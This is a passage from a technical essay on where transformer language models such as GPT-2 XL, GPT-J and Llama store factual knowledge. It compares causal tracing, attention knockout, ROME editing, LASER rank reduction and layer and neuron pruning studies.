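The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

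Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where restoration helps. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

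The peak at layer 15 doesn't by itself show that layer 15 stores the facts, because a vector restored there contains everything that earlier layers added. If the researchers restore the vector much earlier, it may not yet contain the whole name, because the name's other tokens are still corrupted. If they restore it much later, attention may already have carried corrupted information to the end of the prompt. The peak therefore marks a stretch of the network after the model has gathered information about the subject and before it has passed that information on.

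A second experiment by Meng and colleagues gives better evidence about which components matter. They restored a vector as before but held the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring them in higher layers still worked. Doing the same with the attention outputs did not make a similar difference. So the vectors in the lowest layers help mainly because MLPs between them and the higher layers process them further.

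*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated these tests on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Attention in its earliest layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, probably because it was joining the pieces of the name. But the curve again stayed the same when attention was held fixed, so attention did not seem decisive for recalling the fact at that token.

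Meng and colleagues hypothesize from the GPT-2 XL results that middle-layer MLPs recognize the subject and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. But the noise hides the subject's identity as well as the fact. Restoring a vector that encoded only "this is the Space Needle" would also help the model if a later layer could supply "Seattle". Causal tracing can't easily distinguish that vector from one that already encodes the city.

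Layer 15 is less than a third of the way up the network, so this result is compatible with Gromov and colleagues' claim about shallow layers, even though Meng and colleagues call that region the middle.

### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the later steps in the same two models. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should be completed with "Apple".

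They first prevented the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject's name, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. When the window covered middle to upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, and the layers that mattered most were earlier. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and information about the subject afterwards.

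To find out what the subject's vector contained by then, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the name. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for the "Iron Man" vector included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This rate rose through the network to nearly 50%. It was only 4.1% for the average of the name's original embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

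Most of the increase depended on early MLPs. Zeroing their outputs at the last token of the name, for ten consecutive layers, cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues conclude that both early and middle-layer MLPs store facts.

This is evidence for fairly shallow storage, but as with deleting early layers, the damage could come from losing MLPs that only prepare the name for later layers. The intervention is more selective than deleting layers because it changes only one token position and leaves attention in place. But it still removes the MLP outputs of ten layers at once, so it can't show how much any one layer stores.

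The last step is to select the requested attribute. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer ranked first in attention's output at the last token in at least one layer. For MLP outputs, the figure was 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before attention extracted it, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token.

Some attention heads appear to store facts themselves. Geva and colleagues checked whether a head's weights alone linked any token of the subject's name to the answer. They found such a head for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. If these heads do store facts, part of the knowledge is in attention weights in the upper half of the network rather than in MLPs.

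The check is approximate because it uses the original token embeddings, whereas the heads normally process enriched vectors. It is still more direct evidence about storage than a drop in accuracy because it examines the weights themselves. The links don't account for most of the extractions, so many facts may come mainly from MLPs in earlier layers.

### One fact under different deletions

The prompt about Beats Music shows how deleting layers at each depth should affect recall. Early layers join "Beats" and "Music" into a name. Early and middle MLPs then add associations, including "Apple", at the position of "Music". Attention brings the relation to the last token, "by", and heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the position of "Music". The last layers adjust the final probabilities.

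A simplified formula for the evidence that reaches the last token is

$$E = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \, u^\top W_j \left( x_s^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell < j} m_s^{(\ell)} \right)$$

where $x_s^{(0)}$ is the embedding at the position of "Music" and $m_s^{(\ell)}$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds there. A head in layer $j$ pays attention $\alpha_j$ to that position, the matrix $W_j$ transforms what it reads, and $u$ is the output direction for "Apple". The formula leaves out normalization and changes in how later layers respond.

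Suppose the MLPs in layers 6 to 15 each add one unit of evidence for "Apple" at the position of "Music". One head in each of layers 30, 33 and 36 then copies a fifth of the evidence there to the last token. With every layer intact, the last token receives $3 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ units.

| Layer deleted | What the model loses | Evidence for "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6.0 |
| First layer | The input format that all later layers need | Probably close to 0 |
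| Layer 10 | One of ten stored contributions | 5.4 |
| Layer 33 | One of three heads that extract the answer | 4.0 |
| Layer 45 | Nothing on this route | 6.0 |

Deleting layer 33 does more than three times as much damage as deleting layer 10, although only layer 10 stores part of the fact. Someone who ranked layers by damage would therefore wrongly place the fact in layer 33. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found could reduce the damage from either deletion, and an attention head that stored the link between Beats Music and Apple would change the interpretation of layer 33.

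Removing layers 24 to 46 would delete all three heads and reduce the evidence at the last token to zero, but leave all ten units at the position of "Music". The model would still store the fact but could not produce it.

The flat MMLU scores after deep cuts are rather puzzling. The block that Men and colleagues removed from Llama-2-7B would run from about layer 32 to layer 44 at the same relative depth in GPT-2 XL, a range that contains many of the extraction heads. Llama-2 may extract facts earlier, or have enough extraction heads outside the block to keep its scores up. Answering a multiple-choice question may also work differently from completing a sentence. Testing attention knockout on MMLU questions in Llama-2 could help decide between these explanations.

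### Editing facts where tracing does not find them

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing individual facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that converts a key vector $k$ into a value vector $v$. The key comes from the MLP's activity at the last token of the subject, and an optimization procedure finds a value that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

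$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $k_*$ and $v_*$ are the new pair and $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, while $C$ helps to limit the effect on other keys.

After one edit, GPT-2 XL treated Pierre Curie as a medical researcher instead of a physicist, even in differently worded prompts, but it still gave the same field as before for the physicist Robert Millikan. Edits at the last token of the subject generalized best at layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

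In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For many facts, the largest effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that earlier editing methods used. Some were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at several depths and measured how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

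Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, which suggests that tracing does not identify the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

The second figure overstates the objection. ROME's average success exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer's failure, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2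 percentage points.

The failure to predict erasure is especially relevant to layer deletion. If a fact had a single location, changes there should erase it most effectively. However, an edit can suppress an answer without removing the fact, just as it can introduce a new answer without removing the old one.

Hase and colleagues partly defend causal tracing. They argue that it measures where vectors carry factual information, whereas editing tests where a change can alter the answer. Since each layer adds to a running total, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them.

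Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, partly because earlier work had found that layers could be reordered with little effect. Lad and colleagues later swapped layers and found some support for that flexibility. But Hase and colleagues find overriding surprising, since later layers need suitable input and one can't rearrange layers arbitrarily.

Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as a reason to study how models recall a fact instead of looking for one place where it is stored. The route they describe from subject to answer explains how an edit in one layer could work even if other layers normally supply the fact, because attention can extract whatever ends up in the subject's vector. This explanation doesn't make tracing a better way to choose which layer to edit.

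A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact and pass it on, but not that training put the original fact there. As a result, ROME's good results at layer 18 add less support for the traced location than they first seemed to.

### Simplifying late layers can improve recall

A late layer can contain both useful information and interference. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that removing most of the detail from one weight matrix sometimes makes a model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), breaks a matrix into components,

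$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

ordered by the size of $\sigma_i$, and keeps only the largest ones. Each component responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes in one output direction $u_i$. The researchers tried different matrices, layers and amounts of reduction, and kept the change that helped most, without any further training.

In GPT-J, reducing the rank of MLP matrices in early layers raised the loss on factual questions, but doing so from around layer 20 onward lowered it. The best single-layer reduction raised accuracy on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built to test editing, from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains came mostly from facts that were rare in the training data. Perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix.

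Before the reduction, the model usually answered these questions with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the smaller components of the matrix, the model gave either these common words or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that these components had been interfering with facts stored weakly in the model.

Removing components can't teach the model new facts, so at least some of the recovered answers must already have been available in its weights. But better guessing could explain part of the gain. CounterFact has only 749 different answers for its 21,919 records, so a model that stops answering "the" and starts naming plausible languages will sometimes name the right one without recalling the person's mother tongue.

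The result makes deletion experiments harder to interpret, because removing a late layer could erase some facts and make others easier to produce. If these effects canceled out, the score would stay flat even though the layer had stored facts. LASER also keeps the largest components, which could encode facts, so it doesn't show that the model can do without the whole layer. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where models store facts.

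### Ranking layers by lost accuracy

Two later studies removed parts of newer models to see which layers mattered for knowledge. *PruneCD* ranks layers by how much the TruthfulQA score falls when each one is deleted. In its example for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it selects layers 6, 7, 9 and 12, which are at roughly the same relative depth as the traced peak in GPT-2 XL.

The selection first narrows the layers to the half whose removal least harms perplexity, which probably excludes the earliest ones. TruthfulQA also tests whether models avoid popular misconceptions, so a deletion that makes the model favor a myth can lower the score even if the model still stores the truth. With 790 questions and an original score of 38.6%, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so small differences between layers may be partly noise.

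The results of *PruneCD* also cast doubt on the idea that these layers specialize in facts. The method compares the full model's token probabilities with those of a copy without the selected layers, then favours tokens whose probability is higher in the full model. This raised the score from 67.00 to 67.49 on TriviaQA, which tests trivia, and from 77.18 to 81.43 on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. If the layers mainly stored facts, one would expect the trivia score to rise more than the mathematics score.

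Another experiment removed eight consecutive layers from the same model and tested it on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. On average, 15.5 of the intact model's 25 most probable tokens stayed in the top 25. When the model instead exited before those eight layers, the overlap was only 0.43. Much of the information needed to rank possible answers therefore survived the loss of a quarter of the layers. Overlap doesn't measure accuracy, though, and common words could account for some of it.

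Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, removed individual MLP neurons instead of whole layers. Their method, DART, adds up each neuron's squared activity over a stretch of text and keeps the most active ones. To compare depths, they removed 70% of the neurons from one layer of Llama-3.2-3B at a time and tested the model on different MMLU subjects. Accuracy tended to fall when the layer was early, but often stayed the same or improved when it was later.

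The effects varied by subject, with accuracy often rising on high school biology and consistently falling on high school world history. Tyagi and colleagues infer that biology depends on a compact group of neurons and history on many. But many MMLU world history questions ask about a quoted historical passage, so they test reading as well as recall, which could also explain the difference. The number of questions per subject also limits precision. At 70% accuracy on 250 questions, for example, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points.

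Removing 70% of MLP neurons across all layers had a much larger effect, cutting MMLU accuracy from 58.14% to 28.51%. That left about a tenth of the original margin over guessing. So the layers that seemed unimportant individually were not all dispensable together, although damage to the sensitive early layers could explain much of the drop.

Tyagi and colleagues use a text-generation example to show why a model may need some neurons only for certain topics. They had a model write about electric cars and then about Italian food. After 100 tokens, they removed half the MLP neurons, choosing which to keep while the text was still about cars. The model continued writing about cars but produced only repetitive headings for the section on food. Restoring the neurons at token 400 let it write that section. When they waited until token 500, it failed even with all its neurons back, apparently because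 the text it had already written prevented it from recovering.

### The three pictures compared

The tracing and knockout results come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models. In mixture-of-experts models, layers send each token to only some of several MLPs, called experts, so a fact can be present at a given depth but inaccessible if the token goes to the wrong expert. Measuring depth alone would miss this. Cheng and colleagues' Engram model doesn't settle where models store facts across depth either, because they chose the layers at which its memory would supply vectors.

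The table compares the three pictures of storage with the deletion results and the evidence from other methods. The predictions assume that the rest of the network can still read out an answer, except in entries that mention read-out.

| Evidence | Shallow layers store facts | Middle layers store facts and later layers read them out | Most layers store facts | Finding | Does it separate the pictures? |
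|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing deep blocks, tested on MMLU | Flat until the cut reaches storage | Flat while enough read-out remains | Gradual fall, or flat if layers hold copies | Flat, then sudden collapse, in Llama-2 | No |
| Deleting one layer, tested on TriviaQA | Largest losses in shallow layers | Losses in storage and read-out layers | Small losses at many depths | Small losses beyond the first few layers | Weakly favours spread storage |
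| Exiting halfway, with written and multiple-choice answers | Both formats survive | Written answers fail first | Written answers fail first | Written answers failed almost completely | Weakly, since early exit also disrupts read-out |
| Causal tracing | Early peak | Peak in middle MLPs | Peaks at different depths for different facts | Average peak at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, with wide variation between facts in GPT-J | Partly: the average fits shallow or middle storage, and the variation fits spread storage |
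| Silencing MLPs at the subject | Early MLPs matter most | Middle MLPs matter most | MLPs at many depths matter | Early MLPs mattered most | Favours shallow storage, unless those MLPs mainly prepare the name |
| Links in attention weights | Few links in upper layers | Upper heads extract facts but don't store them | Some upper heads store facts | Links for 30–39% of extractions, mostly in upper layers in GPT-2 XL | Yes: counts against storage only in shallow or middle layers |
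| Editing individual facts | Best in shallow layers | Best in middle layers | Effective at many depths | Effective at nearly every tested depth in GPT-J | No, because edits can override other layers |
| Simplifying late MLPs with LASER | Little loss, possibly a gain | Little loss, possibly a gain | Loss of facts stored there | Gains from about layer 20 of GPT-J | Weakly, since the largest components remain |
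| Ranking layers with *PruneCD* | Shallow layers rank highest | Middle or read-out layers rank highest | No narrow group stands out | Layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32 in one example | No, because of the initial filter and TruthfulQA |
| Removing MLP neurons with DART | Early layers are sensitive | Middle layers are sensitive | Many layers are sensitive, depending on the subject | Early layers tended to be sensitive, with large differences between subjects | Weakly, since early damage affects all later layers |
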